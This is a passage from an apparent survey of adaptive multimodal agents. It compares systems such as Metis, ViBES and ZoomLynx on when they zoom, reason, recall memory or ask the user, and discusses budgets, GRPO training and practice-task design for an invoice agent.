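| Metis | No separate choice | Yes | No, searches outside sources | No | Imitation, then HDPO | Efficiency signal for tool calls |
| ViBES | No separate choice | Yes | Searches a fixed collection, not its own past | No | Imitation, then GRPO | Ten calls |
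| iSHIFT | Always, by a fixed amount | Yes | No | No | Supervised only | None |
| Proof-of-Perception | Can add reasoning steps | Yes | No | No | Policy gradient for the controller | 16 units |
| Four-stage manager | Yes | No | Earlier results from the same run | No | None, uses prompts | Model calls |

Other systems cover fewer of the four decisions. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes A²FM, which learns when to answer directly and when to use tools, and IKEA, which learns to rely on its own knowledge before searching.

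The smart-home agent in *OmniSmartHome* (2026) uses memory to decide when to look closer. It generally avoids extra perception tools because they add latency, but favors them in situations where they helped during training. It finds those situations by running the same training episode once with the tools and once without. The invoice agent could use its records similarly, for example to remember that one supplier's scans are always blurred.

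Extending one of these systems to all four choices would require a shared budget. ZoomLynx, from Wei and colleagues, already gives its policy the number of zooms left and removes the zoom option when none remain. A count of calls across all four choices would be misleading because it would treat a zoom and a question to the bookkeeper as equal. The policy would need to know how much time is left before the payment is due, and it would need separate penalties for using tokens and for taking up the user's attention.

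Training would also need many more comparisons. AdaptThink has two modes and forces half of its rollouts into each so that neither disappears. Four yes-or-no choices have 16 combinations at a single step, ignoring the order in which the agent uses them, and GRPO often samples only 8 or 16 rollouts per task. Trying every combination at every step would be impractical, so training would have to start from examples that already use all four choices sensibly.

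The practice tasks would also have to make all four choices useful, or training could teach the agent that one choice is always enough. Some invoices would need a blurred total that the agent can read by zooming in, and others a total that is unreadable at any resolution. Some payment records would have to be out of date, and the simulated user would sometimes have to reply too late. Researchers could then remove one choice at a time, as Feng and colleagues did with AGILE, and measure how the agent's use of the other three changes.
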